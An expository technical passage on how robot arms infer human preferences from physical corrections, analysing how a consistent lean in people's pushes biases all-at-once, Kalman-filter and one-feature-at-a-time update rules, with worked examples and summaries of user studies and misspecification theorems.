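The right-hand side measures how well the update points toward the truth, and how far there is still to go. The left-hand side grows with the size of the step. Now apply the test to two identical pushes of (0.3, 0.2), starting from weights of (0, 0), which are 0.5 away from the truth:

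| | Remaining error before the push | alpha × \|g\|² | 2 × (e · g) | Distance from the truth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First push | (0.5, 0) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Second push | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The same push helps the first time and does harm the second. At first, there is enough table error to remove that the correction outweighs the lean. By the second push, most of the table error is gone, and the lean adds to a person weight that is already too high. The robot ends at (0.6, 0.4), having overshot on the table too.

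A push in exactly the right direction can also fail the test if the step is more than twice as long as the remaining error. In Mehta and colleagues' opening example of overcorrection, a person trying to keep a robot arm away from a pitcher pushes the arm too hard. The robot alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and never settles on what the person wants.

At a learning rate below about 0.31, the second push of (0.3, 0.2) would have helped instead of overshooting. Smaller steps still don't remove the error caused by the biased direction of the pushes. Pushes in a fixed direction can only move the weights along the straight line from (0, 0) through (0.3, 0.2), and the nearest point on that line is about 0.277 from (0.5, 0). The first push had already brought the weights within about 0.283, so more pushes in the same direction could bring them only slightly closer.

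The test treats an error of 0.1 in the table weight as equal to an error of 0.1 in the person weight, though one may alter the path much more, so a shorter distance doesn't always mean less regret. Passing the test once guarantees only that this one step brings the weights closer to the true ones. The test also needs the true weights, so the robot can't use it to screen pushes as they arrive. Mehta and colleagues instead use it in advance to train a new update rule on simulated people whose true weights they chose.

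### A simulated person who leans

Losey and colleagues ran the whole loop in a simulation with these true and starting weights. The robot is a point that carries the cup across a plane from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The simulated person corrects it whenever the cup is more than a set margin from the person's desired path.

The experiment compared two versions of this person. One always makes the ideal correction, which guides the cup exactly back toward the desired path. The other draws each correction from a bell curve whose center is shifted from the ideal correction, so the cup tends to come closer to their body. Each version taught two robots. One robot used the all-at-once update, and the other used the one-at-a-time update, which changes only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most.

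With the ideal person, the two robots behaved identically. Each needed correcting only over the first few timesteps and learned the right weights.

When the simulated person's corrections were noisy and biased toward their own body, they had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, on average over 100 simulations. Early in the task, the all-at-once robot's weight on the person feature rose, and the cup moved toward the person. The person spent part of the second half of the task struggling to reverse this, because their later corrections came from the same shifted bell curve and were still biased toward them even as they tried to push the cup away.

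This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the arithmetic suggests, at least in a small, simple setting. The difference of 1.68 timesteps between the two averages shows how much less correcting the person did with the one-at-a-time update, not how much extra correcting the bias caused. Measuring the effect of the bias would require comparing the biased person with the ideal person using the same robot, and Losey and colleagues give no average for the ideal person.

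The simulation also can't separate the effects of noise and bias, because one simulated person had both and the other had neither. Two more simulated people would have separated them, one with only random errors and one with only a bias. According to the arithmetic, bias alone should raise the person weight in nearly every run, while random errors alone should raise it in some runs and lower it in others. With only about five corrections per run, noise might well account for a good part of the extra work. Mehta and colleagues' model of a simulated person could support this experiment, since it has separate settings for the size of the random errors and for the bias.

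Unlike most people, the simulated person also always knows exactly where the cup should be and corrects every deviation beyond the margin without getting tired. The simulation covers only one task.

### What undoing costs

In the simulation, undoing what the robot wrongly learned takes extra timesteps of correction. A real person at a table also has to work out that the robot has learned something wrong and put up with the mistake until they have removed it.

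Losey and colleagues found signs of undoing when 12 people physically corrected a real robot arm. In a task where both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, the all-at-once robot's weights moved away from the true ones partway through. They interpret this as people accidentally teaching the robot something wrong and then having to reverse it. Participants also reported significantly more undoing with the all-at-once robot than with the one-at-a-time robot, on a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether some corrections had only been meant to fix the effects of earlier ones.

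Yet the total force people applied and the time they spent in contact with the arm did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the physical measurements did not confirm the extra work seen in the simulation. Twelve people may be too few to detect it. People may also leave some mistakes uncorrected, which a simulated person with a fixed margin never does.

Mehta and colleagues' own user study, which also had 12 participants, gives some support to this second explanation. With two earlier learning rules, one of them the one-at-a-time update, some people gave up after a few corrections and had short correction times but high regret. Others spent a long time correcting the robot and still ended with high regret. A short correction time can therefore mean that the robot learned quickly or that the person stopped trying, so it is not very informative without a measure of the final behaviour.

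Sometimes people know that a push will have a side effect and plan to repair it with the next push. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), nine people corrected two robot arms that were carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. They were told to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but they could push only one arm at a time. The best they could do was to move one arm toward the right place, which distorted the bag a little, and then move the other to restore its shape.

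The robot had to work out which of three possible objectives the person had. When it interpreted each push separately, it was right only 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. It took the first push as a sign that the bag's shape didn't matter. Sometimes the correct objective started out as the most probable but lost its lead after more pushes. When the robot instead interpreted the pushes as a sequence, allowing that an early push might make sense only in light of a later one, it was right 82% of the time.

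Li and colleagues' robot chose among fixed objectives instead of adding up feature differences, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the all-at-once update. With that update, a push that changes the feature counts by (0, −0.2) exactly cancels an earlier change of (0, 0.2), but such a push is hard to produce. The robot replans after the first push, so the second push bends a different path, and the same force in the opposite direction won't necessarily change the counts by the same amount. By then the cup is also closer to the person along much of its route, and they may have to correct that before they can return to correcting its height.

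## Why more data and better statistics do not remove the bias

If a person's pushes lean to one side, an engineer might try collecting more of them, or replacing the simple update rule with a statistical method that keeps track of its own uncertainty. A short argument suggests that neither will help:

1. The robot infers preferences through a human model.
2. The human model has no term for a consistent lean.
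3. The robot therefore counts the lean as a preference.
4. More corrections therefore make the robot surer of that preference.

The opening claim is hard to dispute, because a robot can't interpret a push without a model of the human. The rest of the argument depends on the method, so a fair test needs a method that tries to represent uncertainty.

### A robot that tracks its own uncertainty

The update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues keeps a single best estimate of the weights. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) objects that a robot using such a rule acts as if it fully understood the person after every correction. In the paper's example, someone pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop near a table. The push moves the cup away from both, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy to have coffee over the table.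 A robot that tracked its uncertainty could be confident about the laptop and still unsure about the table.

Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the person's weights, and each correction is a measurement. The filter rests on two assumptions:

weights now = weights before + process noise

feature counts of the corrected path = feature counts of the ideal path + observation noise

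The process noise represents small changes in the person's preferences between corrections, and the observation noise represents their errors in following the path they are aiming for. Both are normally distributed around zero, so the person's errors can be large but must average out to zero. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice.

The filter stores an estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix, P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are linked. It updates the estimate by

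new theta = old theta + K × (Phi of the corrected path − Phi of its own path)

This is the old rule with the learning rate replaced by a matrix K, the gain. The gain is large when the robot is unsure of the weights and small when it is sure. The filter computes the gain and the new covariance as follows:

K = (P + M) × Hᵀ × [H × (P + M) × Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

new P = (I − K × H) × (P + M)

M and N are the covariances of the process noise and the observation noise, I is the identity matrix, and H describes how much the ideal path's feature counts change when the weights change.

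Neither formula includes the new correction, so the robot can calculate in advance how certain it will be after receiving it. Losey and O'Malley's robot uses this to compare scenes that differ in where the laptop is or where the robot starts, and picks the one that will leave it least uncertain.

But this also means that the robot becomes equally confident after the next push whether the person corrects accurately, with a consistent bias or at random. Earlier corrections have some indirect influence because H depends on the current estimate, but a surprising correction never lowers the robot's confidence in its human model.

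### What 399 corrections do

Take a single weight, for the cup's closeness to the person's body. The true weight is 0, and the person's lean is 0.2. The robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, and the observation noise also has a variance of 1. To keep things simple, there is no process noise, and H is 1. After n corrections, the filter's average estimate and its standard deviation are

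estimate = 0.2 × n / (n + 1)

standard deviation = 1 / √(n + 1)

| Corrections | Estimate | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 0.192 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 0.198 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 399 | 0.1995 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

By the last row, the robot infers, with near certainty, a preference that the person doesn't have. A 95% interval for the weight would then contain the true value only about 2% of the time.

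More data generally does not remove the bias from a statistical model that leaves something out. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the truth lies outside the model, belief concentrates around whichever available answer fits the data best. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that the resulting intervals can contain the truth less often than they should, by an arbitrarily large margin.

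The estimate levels off at 0.2 because this person aims for the ideal path every time and misses by the same amount on average. For such a person, the plain update rule's estimate would also level off at 0.2, but random errors would keep it fluctuating around that value. The filter's fluctuations die out because its gain falls from 1/2 at the first correction to 1/400 at the last.

The small gain also makes the error hard to undo. If the person stopped being biased after 399 corrections, it would take another 400 to halve the error.

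The robot becomes this overconfident only after many corrections. After five, which is plenty for one cup of coffee, the estimate is about 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the robot is appropriately unsure. The true value falls outside the usual 95% interval only after about 100 corrections. This overconfidence therefore matters mainly for a robot that serves the same person for weeks, or one that pools corrections from many people who lean the same way.

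A designer could prevent the false certainty by adding process noise. With a process variance of 0.01 per correction, the standard deviation never falls below about 0.31, so the average estimate stays within one standard deviation of the truth. But the estimate would still centre on 0.2, and the robot would be just as unsure about someone with no lean.

Cautious planning has a similar limit. Once corrections end, Losey and O'Malley's risk-averse robot takes its estimate and the values one standard deviation to either side, and plans for the worst of them. After 24 corrections, that range runs from about −0.01 to 0.39 and barely includes the true value. After 399, it runs from 0.15 to 0.25 and excludes the true value, so even at its most cautious, the robot plans as if the person wants the cup close.

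### What "biased" meant in the simulations

Losey and O'Malley tested their filter on simulated users whom they call biased, and it did well. The robot carried coffee through 48 possible scenes, which differed in the robot's starting point and the positions of a laptop and a table. The true weights on the two features were +1 and −1, and the robot started with both at 0.

Losey and O'Malley compared three robots. The first used the preference perceptron, the plain update rule, and the second used the Kalman filter. Both were tested on random scenes over 100 runs. The third used the filter and chose its own scenes, which involved no chance, so one run was enough. To make the comparison fair, they matched the perceptron's learning rate to the filter's average gain. Both filter robots learned faster than the perceptron, with smaller errors in the weights and less regret. Choosing scenes helped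 most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly.

The corrections in these simulations were biased because the simulated person moved only the point on the robot's path that was furthest from where they wanted it, bringing it closer to the ideal path. The corrected path therefore fell well short of the ideal one, which breaks the filter's assumption about noise. But every correction went in the right direction, and there was nothing left to correct once the robot's path was ideal.

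A person whose corrections are consistently biased keeps pulling the cup toward their body even when the robot's weights are right, which moves the weights away from their correct values. The simulations are good evidence that the filter handles incomplete corrections, but they don't test consistent bias. Adding a fixed amount to one feature count of every corrected path would be a small change to the simulation and would test it.

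### Which errors a human model can survive

A method other than the Kalman filter might be less sensitive to errors in the human model. Several theorems about inverse reinforcement learning address the more general question of how far people can depart from that model before the robot learns the wrong reward. Most of these theorems concern a robot that watches someone perform a task, but the same question applies to one that receives pushes.

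In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors the common human models tolerate when the robot has unlimited data. The model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. With the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, the robot will learn a reward with the right optimal behaviour as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. If the robot must also correctly rank all the worse ways of behaving, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong temperature, meaning a wrong guess about how consistently the person picks good actions.

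The theorem's condition that the most frequent action be the best one separates noise from bias. If someone's hand trembles, their pushes scatter around the best push, which is still the most common, so the Boltzmann model can work even with a lot of trembling. But if someone leans, their most common push is a little off to one side, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply even when the lean is slight.

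A small error in the human model can cause a large error in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that, for any data set of continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the robot's squared error in the reward exceeds half of the largest possible value.

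Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose weight is near 0 is better off with low numbers, and someone whose weight is near 1 is better off with high ones. The person in the example has a weight near 0 but greatly overvalues a very narrow range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that their behaviour as a whole barely differs from the robot's model of it. The robot happens to see them choose 1 and concludes that their weight is near 1. The example requires the person's bias to fall exactly where the robot happens to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

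Their second result is more hopeful. Suppose that the logarithm of the probability of each action, as a function of the weights, curves downward at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The error is relative to the weights that the correct human model would give on the same data. As the human model improves, the guaranteed limit on the error falls in proportion.

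The worked example meets this condition with c equal to 1. The real and modelled corrections follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.2 apart, so the divergence between them is 0.02. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.04, which equals the actual squared error of 0.2 squared. So a lean can produce an error as large as the theorem allows. The bound doesn't depend on the number of corrections, so only a better human model can lower it.

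Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. This is a consistent bias in real human behaviour, though not in pushes on a robot. When the researchers gradually blended the players' actual behaviour into the robot's model of human behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

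Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between two sets of numbers, because rewards can be numerically close and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. They also point out that the condition on curvature is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often it holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

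Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards by how the rewards rank behaviours. They prove that, under this measure, no continuous human model guarantees that a small change in behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, someone with a very faint preference for a near cup and someone with an equally faint preference for a far one behave almost identically, but their rewards are as far apart as possible because the measure ignores the strength of preferences. Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about how actions affect the world, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

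These are worst cases over a very wide range of possible rewards, and the coffee robot has only two weights to learn. The fixed weight on path length also sets a scale for those two weights, so numerical distance is more informative here than in general. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results. The bound from Hong and colleagues is probably the better guide for the coffee robot.

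The two sides agree that a lean causes limited error when a slightly different reward would explain the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a given size if and only if the person acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a robot that chooses the situations in which it watches an expert. If a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the robot's estimates end up within a fixed distance of the true weights, along the directions that the robot can observe. A lean of 0.2 that looks just like a weight of 0.2 meets this condition. Such guarantees limit the error from a lean but don't remove it.

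### Options the person never had

A human model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

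A robot can misinterpret pushes on its arm in the same way. With the two-jointed arm described earlier, a push straight down moves the cup 2 cm lower and 1 cm closer to the person. If the robot assumes that the cup could have moved straight down, it will infer that the person rejected that path because they wanted the cup closer. If it knew that every path that lowered the cup also brought it closer, it would learn only that the person cares more about the cup's height than about any discomfort from having it closer.

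Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which options a person had. They tested several kinds of mistake in small grid worlds, with 24 cases of each kind, and measured the extra loss compared with a robot that knew the real options. In most cases there was no extra loss, because the robot's best path stayed the same. When the robot's list of options contained all the person's real options plus a better one that the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. When the list also left out some of the real options, the average was 2.06 and the highest loss was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

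They suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which makes these disasters less likely. This wouldn't help with the lean, because the straight descent is the sort of option that a generous list includes by mistake.

In their experiment, robots whose lists were too generous in this way tended to be less sure of the reward than a correctly informed robot, which seems to go against the argument about growing certainty. But each robot learned from a single demonstration, so the experiment can't show what happens as evidence builds up.

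### Telling a lean from a preference

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone how much of a person's action comes from bias and how much from preference. If they are right, adding bias to the robot's model of the human is not enough for the robot to separate the two in each push. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

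Suppose a person's corrections always bring the cup closer to their body. They might want it close and be good at getting what they want. They might not care how close it is but tend to pull it toward themselves. They might even want it far away and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that. More observations won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

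Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes that program barely longer, so it is about as simple to say that a person pursues what they want as to say that they perversely pursue what they don't want. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a reward for doing exactly what the person did. A realistic account of someone's biases requires a much longer program. People do manage to judge each other's preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. A robot would also need such assumptions to judge a person's preferences.

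Ordinary corrections can't separate a lean from a weight either, although this is an easier problem than the one in their theorem, which allows for every conceivable planner. If the Kalman filter gets a second hidden number for the lean, both numbers add to the same measurement, and the corrections reveal only their sum. Suppose the robot starts equally unsure about both, with a variance of 1 for each. As corrections accumulate, its estimate of the weight approaches 0.1, and the standard deviation never falls below 0.71. The robot is no longer falsely certain, but it has learned very little. If the designer instead assumes that leans are small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate approaches 0.198 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The filter divides the sum according to the designer's guess about people, and more data can't correct that guess.

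*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves a similar result for people who choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Suppose a user notices only 80% of successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 40% of the time, and the user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 40%. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of these two users is making them, however many choices it sees.

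The observer can do better by intervening, at least for some biases. If it makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against a favourite, will keep choosing it. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes. For example, a user who overlooks some successes sees a run of failures the same way an unbiased user does. A steady physical lean is more like this kind of bias, but pushing a robot arm differs enough from misjudging payoffs that the theorem doesn't carry over directly.

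A robot arm could also separate a lean from a preference by comparing corrections from scenes with different values of H. In the worked example, H is 1, so a weight of 0.2 raises the ideal path's person count by 0.2. In a scene where H is 2, the same preference would raise it by 0.4, but a fixed lean would still add only 0.2. Losey and O'Malley's robot already favours scenes where H is large, which would limit the harm from a fixed lean even if the robot's model had no term for it. In the second scene, the estimated weight would settle at 0.1 instead of 0.2. Both benefits depend on the lean being the same size in both scenes. If it doubled along with H, the comparison could not distinguish it from a preference.

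Moving the person to the other side of the table, as suggested earlier, would reveal a lean only if it came from the arm. A lean from the person's body would move with them, just as a preference would.

### Learning the lean from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how far a robot can get with the modest assumption that people behave in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough alone, because the robot could still decide that a competent person was trying to fail. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

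Shah and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence navigating small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. The researchers recommended a compromise between learning everything and assuming everything.

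Their result is probably too pessimistic for the coffee robot, because the robot wouldn't have to learn a whole way of planning. In the simplest case, a lean is one number per feature. The designer could measure it with the earlier experiment, in which people are told to change only the cup's height. The milder figures in the earlier table are a lean of 0.05 and random errors of 0.1. With those figures, 16 such pushes would measure the lean with a standard error of 0.025, and the robot could then subtract the lean from later corrections. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the instruction supplies knowledge about the person's goal that their behaviour can't.

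*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the same idea further. It also observes that behaviour alone leaves the reward undetermined, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards. The method learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour instead of fitting a model of how people act. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers people whose comparisons between two options are biased only in some situations, and shows that a learner can concentrate its questions on those situations if some signal identifies them. For a robot arm, this might mean measuring the lean in the postures where it is worst.

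A bias that the robot understands can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice in which any rational person would avoid a hole, whatever they wanted, while an overoptimistic person would risk falling in to reach the larger reward. The optimist's mistake reveals which reward they value more. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper found that a robot that knows the type of irrationality can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. A constant bias doesn't help in this way because it adds the same amount whatever the person wants, so the robot can at best remove it.

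The measured lean may also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people mostly assumes that their behavior doesn't change. Someone new to a robot arm will probably handle it differently after a week. If their lean shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 and the robot goes on subtracting 0.05, it will start to learn that they want the cup further away.

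## Updating one feature at a time

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot change only one weight per correction, instead of all of them, to limit the harm from unintended corrections. Losey and colleagues later gave the full derivation and reported a user study comparing the two rules.

The one-at-a-time update assumes that the person means to change only one feature at each timestep of the robot's control loop. A timestep is much shorter than a push, so if someone holds the arm for a second and lowers the cup and then straightens it in one continuous movement, the robot can learn first about the cup's height and then about its angle.

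### Guessing which feature the person meant

The robot observes only the difference in features between its own path and the intended one, so it has to infer which feature the person cared about.

Losey and colleagues start from what a perfect correction would look like. Suppose the person thinks the table weight is too low. If someone raised that weight slightly, the robot would replan, and the feature counts of its best path would shift. For weight i, the direction of the shift is

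J_i = change in Phi of the robot's best path, per unit change in theta_i

J_i has one entry for each feature. For the table weight, it might be (1, 0.2) if the lower route also ran a little closer to the person. Someone who wanted to change only the table weight and corrected the arm perfectly would change the feature counts in this direction.

Real corrections miss, so the next step is a human model that allows for misses:

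P(feature difference, given that the person means feature i) ∝ exp(|J_i · feature difference|)

The dot product is large when the push points along J_i. Its absolute value is used because the person may want to lower the weight or raise it. The robot computes this likelihood for every feature and picks the feature with the highest one. This assumes that all features were equally likely targets before the push.

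Computing J_i is the hard part. The robot would have to nudge each weight, replan the whole path and recount the features, all while someone is holding its arm. Losey and colleagues therefore replace J_i with a list that has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. This amounts to assuming that a change in a weight mostly changes its own feature. The dot product then shrinks to the change in feature i alone, and the most likely target is the feature that the push changed most. The update becomes

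new theta_i = old theta_i + alpha × (Phi_i of the intended path − Phi_i of the robot's own path)

for that one feature, and the other weights stay as they were.

The shortcut saves time and also guarantees that only one weight changes. The exact version doesn't guarantee this, because the robot takes J_i as the direction of the change the person intended. If J_i for the table is (1, 0.2), adding a multiple of it to the weights would raise the person weight too.

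### Why the features need a common scale

A robot that updates only the feature that changes most needs the features to be on comparable scales. Suppose the table feature goes from 0 to 1 over a metre of height, and the person feature goes from 0 to 1 over 30 cm of distance. If a push moves the cup 3 cm down and 1 cm toward the person, the table feature rises by 0.03 and the person feature by 0.033. The robot then infers that the person was mainly trying to bring the cup closer, although the cup moved three times as far downward.

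Both features in this example already run from 0 to 1, so limiting their range isn't enough. Losey and colleagues normalise the features to have the same sensitivity, meaning that a given adjustment should register equally strongly in each. The likelihood also depends on this normalisation. The exponential above must be divided by its total over all possible feature differences to give a probability, and that total is larger for a feature with a longer J_i. The robot can leave out the division only if the totals are equal.

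Equal sensitivity is hard to achieve because there is no natural conversion between a centimetre of height and a degree of tilt. The designer has to choose one, perhaps by measuring how much each feature changes in a typical push, and that choice partly determines which slips the robot ignores.

Optimisation uses a very similar rule for speed. Coordinate descent finds the lowest point of a function by changing one variable at a time, and under the Gauss-Southwell rule, each step changes the variable with the steepest slope. According to *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016), this greedy choice dates back to Gauss. The all-at-once update is a step of gradient ascent on the probability of the person's corrections, so the robot's feature difference is also a slope, and picking its largest entry follows the Gauss-Southwell rule.

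*Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection* (2015) includes a refinement of the rule that also accounts for scale. It divides each variable's slope by the square root of the maximum rate at which that slope can change. Updating the variable with the largest result gives the tightest bound on the next step's progress.

### One push that it fixes and one that it spoils

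The table below shows the result of each rule for two different pushes in the coffee example. The true weights are (0.5, 0) and the starting weights are (0, 0), a distance of 0.5. The learning rate is 1, the features have equal sensitivity, and the person means only to lower the cup.

| Push (table, person) | Update rule | New weights | Distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.2) | All-at-once | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.28 |
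| (0.3, 0.2) | One-at-a-time | (0.3, 0) | 0.20 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | All-at-once | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.42 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | One-at-a-time | (0, 0.3) | 0.58 |

With a push of (0.3, 0.2), the one-at-a-time robot learns the full intended change and ignores the accidental lean. With a push of (0.2, 0.3), the lean is larger than the intended change, so the robot learns the full lean and nothing about the table. It ends up further from the truth than it started, whereas the all-at-once robot still makes some progress.

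In the second case, the update fails the test that Mehta and colleagues derived for whether an update helps, at every learning rate. The update of (0, 0.3) is at right angles to the remaining error of (0.5, 0), so their dot product is zero. The all-at-once update of (0.2, 0.3) passes the test at a learning rate of 1.

Calculating J_i exactly would not have prevented the failure on this push. To see why, we can ignore path length and assume that raising either weight raises its own feature count by one unit and the other count by c units. The same c applies both ways because the robot's path is the best one under its weights. For a push that changes the two counts by a and b, the robot compares |a + c × b| with |c × a + b|. For any c between −1 and 1, the first is larger exactly when |a| is larger than |b|, so the exact rule picks the same feature as the shortcut.

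The bigger problem is that the robot commits fully to one feature even when the evidence barely favours it. Taken literally, the likelihoods for the push of (0.3, 0.2) favour the table over the person by a factor of e to the power 0.1, or about 52% to 48%. For (0.2, 0.3), the odds are reversed. A tiny shift in the evidence therefore switches the robot from learning only about the table to learning only about the person.

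By design, the rule also does not filter out one kind of bias. If someone presses harder than they mean to, the table count changes most and the table weight overshoots, just as it would with the all-at-once update.

### Later pushes are harder to read

A lean that is smaller than the intended change on the first push may not stay smaller, because the intended change shrinks as the table weight approaches its true value and the person pushes more gently. As with the all-at-once update, the outcome depends on whether the lean shrinks too.

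In the simple model from earlier, the person pushes against each remaining error with strength k = 0.6. In the first case, the lean is a fixed share of the push, so the cup always moves two thirds as far toward the person as it does downward, measured in feature counts. The pushes are (0.3, 0.2), then (0.12, 0.08), then (0.048, 0.032), and so on. Because the table count changes most every time, the one-at-a-time robot's weights approach (0.5, 0), and it never learns anything about the person's body.

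Now let the lean be a constant 0.2, however gently the person presses:

| Push number | Push | Feature updated | Weights afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2) | Table | (0.3, 0) |
| 2 | (0.12, 0.2) | Person | (0.3, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.08) | Table | (0.42, 0.2) |
| 4 | (0.048, 0.08) | Person | (0.42, 0.28) |

After two pushes, this robot has the weights that the all-at-once robot had after one, and after four, it has those that the all-at-once robot had after two. Its person weight still ends up at the same wrong value, about 0.33, but takes twice as many pushes to get there.

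If a person's pushes have a constant, unintended lean, updating one feature at a time only delays learning it until the deliberate part of the push is small. Coordinate descent behaves similarly when each step changes the variable with the steepest slope. On well-behaved functions, it reaches the same minimum as a method that changes all the variables together, because a skipped variable is updated once its slope is the steepest.

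The rule therefore removes the effect of a lean that shrinks with the push and stays smaller than the intended change, but only delays the effect of one that stays constant. The delay can still help, because a person who is satisfied after the first push leaves the one-at-a-time robot at (0.3, 0) and the all-at-once robot at (0.3, 0.2). This may partly explain why the simulated person with biased corrections needed fewer of them with the one-at-a-time robot, since that person stopped whenever the cup was close enough to the desired path.

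Random errors also make the robot misread small corrections more often than large ones. With a mild lean of 0.05 and random errors of 0.1 in the person count, the person feature changes the most in less than 1% of pushes when the deliberate part of each push is 0.3. When the deliberate part has fallen to 0.05, the person feature changes the most in about two thirds of pushes.

Updating one feature at a time makes unintended learning easier to undo in one respect. If someone lifts the cup slightly while pushing it away from their body, the robot ignores the lift as long as it is the smaller change.

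The rule also slows learning when someone intends to correct two features at once. If the cup is too high and tilted, one push can fix both, but the robot will learn about only one of them. Mehta and colleagues describe this as a drawback of the filtering.

### Testing the two rules on people

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a study of 12 people aged 18 to 30 from the Berkeley community. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot was the same seven-jointed JACO2 arm as in the study that compared learning with impedance control. Its objective had three features: path length, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's orientation.

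Each participant taught both robots in each of two tasks. In the first task, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table but carried it too high. The robot already had the right weight for the cup's angle, so participants had only one weight to correct. In the second task, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle, and both weights were wrong. Before each task, participants saw the robot's path and the path they should teach it. The researchers varied the order of the conditions from person to person.

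This study had no feature for closeness to the person's body. The side effect to watch for was tilt, because someone pushing the cup down could easily turn it as well.

The results were mixed, although Losey and colleagues had expected the robot that updated one feature at a time to do better on every measure, including how hard and how long people had to push.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
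| --- | --- | --- |
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in cup angle | One-at-a-time smaller | One-at-a-time smaller |
| Final error in table distance | One-at-a-time larger (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| Updates in the wrong direction | One-at-a-time fewer | One-at-a-time fewer |
| Distance the weights travelled | One-at-a-time shorter (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |
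| Force and interaction time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

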